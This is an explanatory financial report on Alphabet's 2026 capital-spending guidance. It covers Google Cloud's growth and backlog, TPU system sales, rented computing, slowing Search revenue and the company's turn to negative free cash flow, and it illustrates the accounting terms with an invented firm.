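# Alphabet's July 2026 increase in capital spending to $195–205 billion: the accounts, the market reaction and the dispute over returns

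## What Alphabet announced in July 2026, and the terms needed to read it

Alphabet is the American company that owns Google, YouTube and the self-driving car firm Waymo. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, and a fast-growing share comes from Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations. Both businesses now rely on AI models, and training and running these models for users requires data centers full of specialised chips. Alphabet is one of the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing. The others are chiefly Amazon and Microsoft, and Meta is usually included because of its scale. Alphabet builds most of its data centers itself, so their cost appears in its accounts as capital expenditure (capex), the cash a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and network equipment. Alphabet's capex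 was $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and $91.4 billion in 2025.

On 22 July 2026, along with its second-quarter results, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending (capex) from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, gave the new range on a call with analysts (AllMind, *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Analysts had expected about $186–187 billion on average, with slightly different figures from Bloomberg and FactSet. A research note of 27 July by S&P Global (2026) put the average at $187.8 billion, using its own Visible Alpha data. Even the bottom of the new range was above all of these. The chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported 82% growth in cloud revenue the same day in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The shares fell 7% the next day (Capital Brief, 2026). The dispute since then has been over whether spending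 on this scale will earn back its cost.

### The terms, in one invented company

The $195–205 billion range is guidance, which is a company's public forecast of its own results or spending, in this case capital spending (capex) for the calendar year. Guidance is not binding, and Alphabet has changed this forecast twice. The other terms are easier to follow using a small company with simple figures.

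Suppose a firm named Millbrook rents out computing. Over one year its customers pay it $100 million, and it pays $60 million for staff, electricity and other running costs (ignoring taxes). The remaining $40 million is its operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in before spending on long-lived assets. In the same year Millbrook buys $60 million of servers, which is its capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so Millbrook's is minus $20 million. It has to cover that shortfall from savings, by borrowing or by selling new shares.

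The servers will work for several years, so Millbrook's accountants spread the $60 million cost over the servers' useful life when they calculate profit. If that is six years, they charge $10 million a year, which is called depreciation. If Millbrook owns no older equipment, its operating income is $100 million of revenue minus $60 million of other operating costs and $10 million of depreciation, or $30 million. Its operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) is 30%. Millbrook therefore made a profit and ran down its cash in the same year. Alphabet was in this position in the second quarter of 2026, when it had an operating profit and negative free cash flow. If Millbrook bought no equipment the following year, its capex would drop to zero, but its depreciation would still be $10 million.

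Suppose one of Millbrook's customers signed a three-year contract worth $90 million at the start of the year and has so far received a third of the service. The remaining $60 million is backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. It is contracted revenue for service the company has not yet delivered. Millbrook can count it as revenue only as it provides the service, which requires working servers on the agreed dates. A company with a large backlog therefore has a reason to spend on equipment early, because late equipment would delay its revenue.

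### How the 2026 figure grew

In October 2025 Alphabet told investors to expect a "significant increase" in capex for 2026 but gave no number. On 4 February 2026 it forecast $175–185 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026; Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* transcript), between 1.9 and 2.0 times the 2025 figure. Analysts had expected far less. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) gives their average forecasts as $115.3 billion in data from LSEG, a financial data firm, and $119.5 billion in Bloomberg's, which would have meant growth of 26% to 31%.

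In April Alphabet raised the range by $5 billion, to $180–190 billion. On its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the company explained that the range now included investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data center projects that Alphabet had finished buying in March. The April change was thus mostly in what the range covered. On the same call Ashkenazi said for the first time that capex in 2027 would "significantly increase" compared with 2026.

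The July revision was three times as large, and no acquisition explained it.

| Date in 2026 | Guidance for 2026 capex | Midpoint | Analysts' average forecast beforehand | Alphabet's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | $175–185 billion | $180 billion | $115.3 billion (LSEG); $119.5 billion (Bloomberg) | First range for the year |
| April | $180–190 billion | $185 billion | $179.3 billion (Visible Alpha) | Investment related to Intersect |
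| 22 July | $195–205 billion | $200 billion | About $186–187 billion (Bloomberg, FactSet); $187.8 billion (Visible Alpha) | Mainly faster delivery of capacity |
| 28 October | $195–205 billion | $200 billion | – | No change |

The April forecast in the table comes from an S&P Global (2026) note of 15 May. The data firms poll different analysts, so gaps of a billion or two between their averages mean little. The difference between February and July is much larger, with the midpoint exceeding the average forecast by more than $60 billion in February and by $12–14 billion in July.

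The July surprise was entirely in planned spending. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 22 July that second-quarter capex was $44.9 billion, against an expected $44.8 billion. Adding the first quarter's $35.7 billion brought the half-year total to $80.6 billion. That left $99–109 billion for the second half under the April range and $114–124 billion under the July range.

### What the money buys

Ashkenazi said the vast majority of second-quarter capex went into technical infrastructure, meaning computing equipment and the buildings and networks it needs. About 60% of that went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Applying this split to the full $44.9 billion gives roughly $27 billion for servers and $18 billion for data centers and networking equipment. Both figures are slightly too high because some capex went to things other than technical infrastructure. Alphabet gave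 the same 60/40 split for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

In October the company grouped networking equipment with servers instead of with data centers. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the third-quarter call, gives the split as 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centers. Because the categories changed, the rise from 60% to 65% is not evidence of a shift toward servers. The newer grouping is more useful for questions about depreciation because it combines the equipment that wears out fastest. Alphabet generally assumes a life of six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers.

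W.Media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet's 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026) noted that Ashkenazi did not specify what the growing demand was for. She gave a little more detail when an analyst asked about future spending, saying that the demand came from outside cloud customers and from across Alphabet's own business. In February she had given a fuller list: model development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory; better service for users and advertisers; cloud customers; and smaller ventures such as Waymo. Alphabet attached no amounts to any of these, which makes it hard to compare the spending with the revenue of a particular business.

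The range excludes some of what Alphabet spends on AI computing. Since the second quarter, Alphabet has delivered complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to customers' data centers. Systems it builds for sale are inventory, and their cost reduces operating cash flow instead of adding to capex. Ashkenazi also said in July that Alphabet would rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own, and that this would modestly reduce profit margins.

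### Buying more, or receiving it sooner

Ashkenazi described the July increase as "primarily due to an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". This could mean that Alphabet had decided to buy more equipment than it planned in April, or that its suppliers and builders were delivering some equipment in 2026 that it had expected to pay for in 2027. Either would raise the 2026 figure by the same amount.

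Suppose Millbrook had planned to spend $60 million on servers this year and $90 million next year, and now raises this year's guidance to $70 million.

| Millbrook's capex, in millions | This year | Next year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $60 | $90 | $150 |
| Buys $10 million of extra servers | $70 | $90 | $160 |
| Receives $10 million of next year's servers in December | $70 | $80 | $150 |

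The last two rows look the same in this year's column, but they have very different implications for the investment's eventual return. Extra servers add $10 million that future customers must pay for. Early delivery leaves total spending unchanged and brings forward both the depreciation and the revenue the servers can earn. It may even be good news if customers are already waiting.

Read literally, "primarily" means that more than half of the $15 billion increase, or more than $7.5 billion, came from faster delivery, but Ashkenazi gave no figure. "Acceleration" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one batch of equipment arrived early, or that Alphabet and its suppliers had learned to build faster and would keep doing so through 2027, in which case the company would end up with more equipment rather than just getting it sooner. Higher prices may also explain part of the increase. Ashkenazi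 had warned in February that the supply and price of components and the timing of payments could all affect reported capex, so some of the increase may have bought nothing additional, but she did not mention prices in July.

A year earlier she had been more explicit. When Alphabet raised its 2025 guidance by $10 billion to $85 billion, she named additional investment in servers, the timing of server deliveries and faster construction as separate causes, in a statement that TechYes quotes. Again, she did not say how much of the increase came from volume and how much from timing. Capex for 2025 ended up $6.4 billion above the raised guidance, and the guidance for 2026 was about double that. Any deliveries brought forward into 2025 did not visibly reduce spending in 2026, because the plan for 2026 had grown so much.

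The outlook for 2027 partly tests whether Alphabet only moved spending forward from next year. If all $15 billion had come from 2027, the 2026 base would be $15 billion higher and the 2027 total $15 billion lower, which would take $30 billion off the growth that Ashkenazi had in mind in April. Yet in July she repeated that capex would rise "significantly" in 2027. This counts somewhat against that explanation but does not rule it out, because a large enough plan for 2027 could still show a big increase after that reduction. The last time Alphabet used the word without a number, capex guidance roughly doubled. Asked about the 2027 budget, Ashkenazi said that demand still outpaced the company's investment and that Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns. Her answer leans toward buying more, but it is a statement of policy and does not show how much of the $15 billion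 was moved forward from 2027.

On 28 October, Alphabet kept its 2026 range at $195–205 billion and again predicted a significant increase for 2027 without giving a figure, according to AlphaSense. Third-quarter capex was $51.4 billion, which brought the nine-month total to $132 billion. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its range. The April range would have required only $48–58 billion, close to what Alphabet spent in the third quarter. By the end of September, the July increase had yet to show in the cash figures, and nearly all of it depended on the fourth quarter. The guidance implies spending of about $5 billion a week in that quarter, so the $15 billion increase equals about three weeks of deliveries and payments. A modest delay around the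 new year could therefore push the 2026 total below the range even if Alphabet bought exactly what it had planned.

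## Sales: cloud growth, signed contracts and the shortage of capacity

Customers eventually have to pay for Alphabet's data centers, and their payments are easiest to see at Google Cloud, which reports its own revenue and profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Cloud's revenue rose 82% from a year earlier to $24.8 billion, and its operating income was $8.8 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion and operating income rose to $11.12 billion from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

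| Google Cloud | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating income | Operating margin | Backlog at quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $13.6 billion | – | $2.8 billion | 20.7% | About $106 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $15.2 billion | – | $3.6 billion | 23.7% | $155 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $6.6 billion | About 33% | Over $460 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $8.8 billion | 35.6% | $514 billion |
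| Q3 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36.2% | $561 billion |

The first-quarter operating income comes from Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*, and the margin beside it is that income divided by revenue.

Second-quarter revenue was $2.3 billion above analysts' estimate of $22.46 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Operating income was 26.3% above expectations, according to S&P Global.

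The margin is better evidence than the revenue, because a company can sell more by charging too little. Cloud's margin rose by 15 percentage points in a year, and about 54 cents of each dollar of revenue it added between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 became operating income. Investors then worried that the margin had peaked, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote in a note quoted in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The margin widened again in the third quarter, but more slowly. Roughly 46 cents of each dollar of revenue added between the first and second quarters became operating income, compared with 39 cents between the second and third.

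### What customers are buying

Google Cloud's two main parts are Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which rents out computing, storage, databases and AI models, and Google Workspace, a set of office programs. In its second-quarter release, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026), Alphabet attributes the growth mainly to GCP, and within GCP to AI infrastructure (chips and networks on which customers run AI), AI solutions (products built on models such as Google's own Gemini) and the older core services.

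These sales overlap. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, told analysts in October that customers who build AI agents on Gemini also buy computing to run them, storage for the agents' memory and databases for the information they use. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports his claim that companies that were already using Gemini Enterprise, the version for businesses, a year earlier had since more than quadrupled their spending. In July Pichai said that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

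Customers' direct use of Google's models more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while cloud revenue doubled. Google (2025) put that use at 7 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per minute in the third quarter of 2025, and NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October call, reports nearly 32 billion a year later. The price of a token depends on the model, and Cloud sells much besides tokens, so usage can outgrow revenue without Google giving computing away. For the same reasons, token counts are a poor substitute for revenue in judging the investment.

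### Systems sold and computing rented out

Part of the growth came from the TPU systems that Google now sells for use in customers' own data centers. Kurian described each system as a complete package of hardware, system software, compilers (programs that translate code for the chip) and optical networking. Google Cloud has more than 100 significant TPU customers, most of whom had probably used the chips only in Google's data centers until now. It has also agreed to offer the systems through the cloud company Oracle and the AI infrastructure provider Crux AI.

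A system sale brings in revenue once, generally on delivery, while a rental brings it in for as long as the customer uses the service. This difference can distort growth rates. Suppose Millbrook, the invented computing firm, raises its rental revenue from $100 million to $140 million and also sells one customer a $20 million system. Its total revenue grows 60%, to $160 million. The next year, rental revenue reaches $180 million, but nobody buys a system. Total revenue growth drops to 12.5%, even though rental revenue grew 29%.

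When Google sells a system, the buyer takes on the risk that the chips will sit idle or become outdated, whereas Google keeps that risk for the life of the equipment when it rents out computing. Strong system sales are therefore good evidence that customers want TPUs, but they do not show whether the data centers in Alphabet's capex will earn back their cost. Cloud growth excluding system sales would be more useful for judging that, but Alphabet has not published the figure.

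Alphabet's statements imply an upper limit on TPU system sales in the second quarter. Ashkenazi said that Cloud's growth had accelerated "meaningfully" even without these systems, so the rest of Cloud must have grown faster than the first quarter's 63%. That puts the rest above $22.2 billion and system sales below $2.6 billion. System sales were probably well below that limit, since an acceleration of one or two percentage points would hardly be meaningful. They could still account for most of the $2.3 billion by which Cloud beat the estimates, depending on how much of these sales analysts had already included in their forecasts.

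The third quarter is harder to interpret. Kurian called system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth and said that growth without them was "very, very strong", but he did not say that growth without them had accelerated again. System sales would have been about $3.1 billion if the rest of Cloud had grown by 82%, the whole segment's rate in the previous quarter, and about $1.9 billion if it had grown by 90%. System sales may therefore account for much of the jump from 82% to 103%, although growth of 82% or 90% in the rest of Cloud would still be very fast for a business of this size.

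Hardware will matter more to sales in 2027. Ashkenazi said in July that in 2027 Alphabet would receive the vast majority of the revenue from its existing system agreements. Google has to build the systems first, and Alphabet's inventory has quadrupled to $10 billion, according to *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* (James, 2026). NetEase reported that Kurian said in October that all the TPU inventory was for signed contracts. If so, unsold systems are unlikely to pile up unless a buyer fails to pay.

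### What the backlog promises

Cloud's backlog more than tripled in the year to September, from $155 billion to $561 billion. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, as Alphabet reported in April, then grew by roughly $50 billion in each of the next two quarters. Since the backlog shrinks as Google delivers services, new contracts must have been worth more than those increases.

Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, cites a slightly larger third-quarter backlog of $567.7 billion from Alphabet's quarterly filing. That figure covers all of Alphabet, while the $561 billion that executives gave on the call is for Google Cloud. The remaining $6.7 billion presumably belongs to the company's other businesses.

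In July Ashkenazi expected just over 50% of the backlog to become revenue within 24 months, and by October the expected share was slightly over 55%. Applied to the two backlog totals, these percentages give about $257 billion and $309 billion. The amount due within two years thus grew by about $52 billion, slightly more than the total backlog grew, and the amount due later stayed near $250 billion. Some of the growth in the two-year amount occurred because contracts move into the 24-month window as time passes. Planned deliveries of TPU systems in 2027 may also have contributed.

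Spread evenly over eight quarters, $309 billion is $38.6 billion a quarter, 26% more than Cloud's entire revenue in the third quarter. Customers who have signed no commitment, or who use more than they committed to, would add to that. The backlog therefore makes a sudden fall in cloud revenue over the next two years unlikely, provided that Google can supply the computing and its customers, including the AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI, can pay.

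Signed contracts are much weaker evidence about profit, because they commit customers to pay but the cost of serving those customers depends on what Google pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Kurian told an investor conference in September that most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts was in committed five-year deals, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud CEO* (2026). A five-year contract that starts when a server enters service would cover most of the server's assumed six-year life. That is reassuring for the equipment behind those contracts, but Alphabet has not said how much of its equipment they cover.

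One of the customers is Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Rijo reports that its contract accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog. The contract is weaker evidence of demand than one with an unrelated customer, because Crux AI still has to find users for the computing. However, it makes up only 3% of the backlog.

### The shortage, and renting from others

Alphabet's executives say they could sell more computing if they had it. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that the company had been short of capacity for several quarters in a row. Alphabet had an incentive to say so on a day when it raised its spending, but other suppliers described the same market. In August CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, told analysts that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" and that prices for older chips were as high as they had been years earlier, or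 higher. CoreWeave also benefits when computing seems scarce, but its statement about older chips is still useful because their prices would normally be the first to fall in a glut.

In a shortage, sales depend on how fast a company can add equipment. Customers are likely to use new servers as soon as they start running, which supports the decision to build quickly. But Google needs a server installed in late 2026 to keep earning money into the 2030s, by which time every hyperscaler will have finished the data centers it is building now. The shortage is therefore good evidence of demand during a server's first year or two, but weak evidence of demand after that.

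Google's own needs cause part of the shortage. Pichai said in July that the company first sets aside the computing it needs to develop its most advanced models, then serves cloud customers and its own products, such as Search and YouTube. If it trained smaller models, it could rent out more chips. The shortage may also be raising revenue by pushing up prices. Asked about supply-chain inflation, Pichai said Google reflected higher input costs in its prices. Alphabet does not say how much of Cloud's growth comes from higher prices, and that part of the growth could disappear once supply catches up.

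Google rents computing capacity from other companies to serve customers sooner. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) describes a deal with SpaceX for graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) at $920 million a month, or about $2.8 billion a quarter and $11 billion a year. Pichai acknowledged that such arrangements could be very expensive for a few months, but argued that a six-month rental could secure a customer who would then stay for years on Google's own, cheaper equipment. This depends on Google finishing that equipment on time, because a delay would prolong the expensive rentals.

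Rent is an operating cost, so it is not counted in capex. If Millbrook had rented its $60 million of servers for $15 million a year instead of buying them, its capex would have been $60 million lower.

| Millbrook's first year, in millions | Buys the servers | Rents the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Staff, electricity and other running costs | $60 | $60 |
| Depreciation | $10 | $0 |
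| Rent | $0 | $15 |
| Operating income | $30 | $25 |
| Capex | $60 | $0 |
| Free cash flow | –$20 | $25 |

The version of Millbrook that rents its servers has the same servers and customers, but its capex is zero. It earns less profit and has far more cash at the end of the year. Anyone who compared the two firms by capex alone would conclude that the renting firm was spending nothing on equipment.

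Alphabet rents computing capacity as well as buying it, so its capex of $195–205 billion understates what it spends on computing. A year's rent to SpaceX equals 5.5% of the midpoint of that range. The two amounts are not fully comparable, since rent pays for one year of use and capex for several, but the rented share is growing. NetEase reports that Alphabet planned to use more outside capacity in the fourth quarter and warned that this would weigh on Cloud's margin. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started, according to Rijo.

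Ashkenazi had given the same warning about the third quarter, but the margin rose. Either the rented capacity was a small part of Cloud's costs or other savings outweighed it. The profit on each added dollar fell from 46 to 39 cents, which fits the warning, but lower margins on TPU systems or higher depreciation would have had the same effect. Ashkenazi declined in July to give a separate margin for TPUs.

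### Setting the gain against the spending

Cloud's operating income was $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $6 billion more than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, Cloud had revenue of $13.6 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*), which at a margin of 20.7% produced operating income of $2.8 billion. Four quarters with the same $6 billion gain would add $24 billion a year, but dividing that amount by Alphabet's capex would not give a reliable measure of return.

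Over the twelve months to June 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow was $185.7 billion and its free cash flow was $53.3 billion, so its capex was $132.4 billion. $24 billion is 18% of that capex. On third-quarter figures, a gain of $7.5 billion, or $30 billion a year, is 19% of about $160 billion of annual capex. The ratio held steady while spending grew by a fifth because profit grew a little faster.

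Still, the 18% is not a return on invested capital, which is yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital used to earn it. The numerator here is not yearly after-tax operating profit, and the denominator, $132.4 billion, also served Alphabet's other businesses and its model training, in proportions the company does not disclose. If half of that sum served cloud customers, the ratio would be 36%.

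Cloud's profit figure, by contrast, overstates the segment's performance because it leaves out the cost of the shared research behind Gemini, which Cloud sells access to. Alphabet reports that cost under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter, mainly because of shared AI research. If Alphabet had charged half of that loss to Cloud, the segment's operating income for the quarter would have been $5.9 billion instead of $8.8 billion. Any such split is arbitrary, because Search uses the same models.

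Much of the equipment bought in those twelve months had yet to bring a full year's depreciation, so current profit overstates what Cloud will earn from it after all costs. But some of the money went into buildings that had not opened and were not yet earning anything. Part of the gain also came from servers bought in earlier years, and from TPU systems and rented chips, which are not in Alphabet's capex.

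With errors this large on both sides, the true return could be well above or below 18%. The example does show that Cloud's additional profit is already tens of billions of dollars a year. That is significant relative to the spending, but at the second-quarter rate it would take more than five years to equal one year's capex.

### Search beside Cloud

Search is a much larger business than Cloud, and its growth slowed as Cloud's sped up. Revenue in "Google Search and other" rose 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut. In dollars, the year-on-year increase shrank from about $9.2 billion in the second quarter to $6.8 billion in the third, while Cloud's grew from $11.2 billion to $15.6 billion.

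Revenue growth slowed because paid clicks grew more slowly. Rijo found in the quarterly filing that clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, against 11% over the first nine months, while the average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. Together, the third-quarter increases in clicks and price account for the 12% growth in revenue. Pichai said in October that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years, so people were clicking on fewer ads than the growth in searches would suggest.

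Management gave several reasons, according to NetEase's summary. One is that queries in AI Mode, the version of Search that answers in conversation, are growing quickly and currently earn less than ordinary ones. The others include exchange rates and weaker advertising in some industries. Ashkenazi had already warned in July that exchange rates would turn from a one-point gain into a slight loss, and that Search would face a harder comparison because its growth had picked up a year earlier. These explanations are plausible, and the one about AI Mode matters most for the investment. Revenue should catch up if AI Mode earns less only because Google has not yet put many ads in it, but if conversational answers leave less room for ads, Google will be spending more on computing to answer questions that bring in less money.

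Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives wrote that the cloud result mattered more than "a lighter Search number". Gerut reports that David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". The accounts partly support Wagner's view. Cloud's operating income rose by $2.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but Alphabet's total fell from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion, so operating income in the rest of the company fell by about $2.5 billion. A $1 billion charge for European fines may explain part of that fall.

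Returns on computing for Search are also harder to observe. When a customer rents a server, the payment appears in Cloud's revenue. When Google uses a server to improve Search, the benefit may be that people keep using Google instead of a rival's chatbot. That could be worth a great deal, but it would appear in the accounts only as revenue that Google didn't lose. The sums at stake are larger than in Cloud. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.5 billion of operating income in the second quarter, four and a half times as much as Cloud, so most of the operating profit available to fund the building program still comes from advertising.

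## Cash flow: how a profitable company spent more than it took in

Alphabet earned $40.8 billion in operating income in the second quarter of 2026 but still spent more cash than it took in. Operating cash flow was $39.1 billion, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and capital spending was $44.9 billion, which left free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion. In the third quarter, operating cash flow recovered a little, but capital spending rose by twice as much.

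| In billions | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $48.4 | $52.4 | $45.8 | $39.1 | $42.3 |
| Capex | $24.0 | $27.9 | $35.7 | $44.9 | $51.4 |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 | $24.5 | $10.1 | –$5.9 | –$9.1 |

Operating cash flow for the two middle quarters, Q4 2025 and Q1 2026, can be calculated from the totals Rijo reports for longer periods. Differences of $0.1 billion are due to rounding.

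Free cash flow over the twelve months to June was still $53.3 billion because that total included two strong quarters from 2025. By the end of September, the twelve-month figure had fallen to $19.7 billion because the third quarter of 2026, at minus $9.1 billion, replaced the third quarter of 2025, at $24.5 billion. The equally strong fourth quarter of 2025 will drop out of the total next.

Press reports in July described the second quarter as Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow in at least a decade, and James's headline called it the first ever. The accounts are consistent with both descriptions. Free cash flow was $67 billion in 2021, according to *Alphabet Inc. (NASDAQ: GOOGL / GOOG)* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and $24.3 billion in the first half of 2025. A year with positive free cash flow can still include a negative quarter, but this is unlikely for Alphabet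 because its capex used to be much smaller. In all of 2024 it was $52.5 billion, about as much as in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter was the second in a row with negative free cash flow, as 정 reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (2026), although the title of a Chinese account of the October results, 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), calls it the first.

### Profits that brought in no cash

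Net income in the second quarter was $112.2 billion, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from $98.0 billion of other income, which Alphabet (2026) attributed primarily to net unrealized gains on equity securities. An unrealized gain is a rise in the value of shares that the owner has not sold.

Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so Alphabet keeps most such holdings on its books at their old value until someone trades the same or similar shares, and then revalues its holding to match. Suppose Millbrook paid $5 million for a tenth of a start-up, and a new investor now buys shares at a price that values the start-up at $200 million. Millbrook's tenth is now worth $20 million, so it reports a gain of $15 million. Adding its $30 million of operating income gives a pre-tax profit of $45 million. Its operating cash flow is still $40 million, because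 the new investor paid the start-up, not Millbrook.

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists $99.0 billion of gains on equity securities, slightly more than total other income because smaller items were negative. Shares in private companies accounted for $77.4 billion, and listed and other shares for $21.4 billion. Only $0.3 billion came from shares Alphabet sold.

*Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026) attributes most of the gain to SpaceX, which went public in June. This can't be checked from the categories in the filing, because SpaceX was private for most of the quarter. At the end of June Alphabet also held $124.3 billion of shares in private companies, $87.9 billion of which it had revalued during the quarter. Most of these shares were in a single company that Alphabet does not name, presumably Anthropic.

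Alphabet could eventually sell its SpaceX shares to help pay for data centers. It held $94.1 billion worth at the end of June, but $80.0 billion worth was under short-term selling restrictions, and restrictions on the other $14.1 billion run through the third quarter of 2027. A sale would not improve free cash flow, because the proceeds would count as cash from investing, not operations.

In the third quarter the effect reversed. Alphabet had a net loss of $8.7 billion on equity securities, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Net income fell 24% even though operating income rose 30%. 정 names SpaceX and Anthropic as the holdings that lost value. Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called the loss "accounting noise". The loss used no cash, but it explains only part of the profit shortfall. Without it, earnings would have been $2.67 a share instead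 of $2.12, still below the $3.02 analysts had expected.

Gains and losses on this scale are new. Annual figures from edgar.tools show a loss of $5.5 billion on securities in 2022, a much smaller loss in 2023 and a gain of $24.6 billion in 2025. The gain in the second quarter of 2026 was about three times the net total for the five years from 2021 to 2025. Because of that gain, net income would have risen sharply in the quarter even if Google Cloud had not grown at all, so it is a poor guide to whether the data centers are earning a return.

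### Capex and working capital

Free cash flow was $33.5 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of the fall came from higher capital spending, but working capital also contributed. Working capital is the money a company has tied up in its daily business, such as unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, minus what it owes its suppliers. When it grows, the company can report a profit before the cash arrives.

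| In billions | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before working capital | $44.6 | $59.7 | +$15.1 |
| Change in working capital | +$3.8 | –$17.4 | –$21.2 |
| Operating cash flow | $48.4 | $42.3 | –$6.1 |
| Capex | $24.0 | $51.4 | –$27.4 |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 | –$9.1 | –$33.5 |

Neither change alone would have pushed free cash flow below zero. If capex had stayed at its 2025 level, free cash flow would have been $18.3 billion. If working capital had added $3.8 billion, as it did a year earlier, it would have been $12.1 billion even with the higher capex.

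Cash from operations before working capital grew 34%, the most encouraging figure in the table, but a fine in the earlier quarter makes the growth look somewhat larger. In the third quarter of 2025 Alphabet (2025) recorded a $3.5 billion European fine that it had not yet paid. The fine reduced profit, and therefore the first row, and improved the change in working capital by the same amount. Without that fine and the $1 billion charge for fines in the third quarter of 2026, the growth is about 26%. Changes in US tax law also affected cash flow in the 2025 quarter, so it is an unusual base for comparison.

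The largest part of the $17.4 billion that working capital absorbed was a $7.8 billion increase in "other assets", a broad category that at many companies includes advance payments to suppliers. If it does here, some of that money is AI investment recorded under a different heading. Unpaid customer bills grew by $3.9 billion, which is normal when sales are rising quickly. Income taxes accounted for $3.7 billion and inventory for $3.2 billion. Alphabet has also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, which Rijo found in the third-quarter filing. If the payment fell in that quarter, it made up almost a third of the total and will not recur.

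Inventory has grown more steadily, from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June and $13.3 billion in September. It consists mainly of TPU systems for sale and devices such as Pixel phones. Over those nine months it used $11.0 billion of cash, more than twice the company's negative free cash flow of $4.8 billion. Alphabet should get this money back with a profit when it delivers the systems, mostly in 2027. Kurian's statement that all the TPU inventory was for signed contracts makes that likely, though some customers may be able to back out. Alphabet notes that its agreements may include options that it has to treat as rights of return.

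Working capital probably also explains why the third-quarter figure surprised analysts. They had expected free cash flow of minus $2.7 billion and capex of $55.1 billion, according to 凤凰网, which implies operating cash flow of about $52.4 billion, $10 billion more than Alphabet reported. Analysts had raised their estimates of third-quarter capex by 11.3% after the July announcement (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), but Alphabet spent less than they expected, so free cash flow missed their forecast by less than operating cash flow did.

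### What free cash flow leaves out

Capex counts equipment when Alphabet pays for it, which may be months after delivery. At the end of June, Alphabet had yet to pay for $29.1 billion of property and equipment it had received, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. The $29.1 billion equals about two months of capex at the second-quarter rate. If Alphabet had paid for everything on delivery, its free cash flow for the twelve months to June would have been about $35 billion instead of $53.3 billion. Free cash flow therefore began to fall earlier than the reported figures suggest, and paying the outstanding bills will reduce it in later quarters.

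Free cash flow also excludes the purchase of other companies. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets, and another $22.1 billion on shares in private companies and similar investments. These purchases exceeded its free cash flow of $4.3 billion by more than $51 billion. The acquisitions included Intersect, but not all of this spending went into AI computing.

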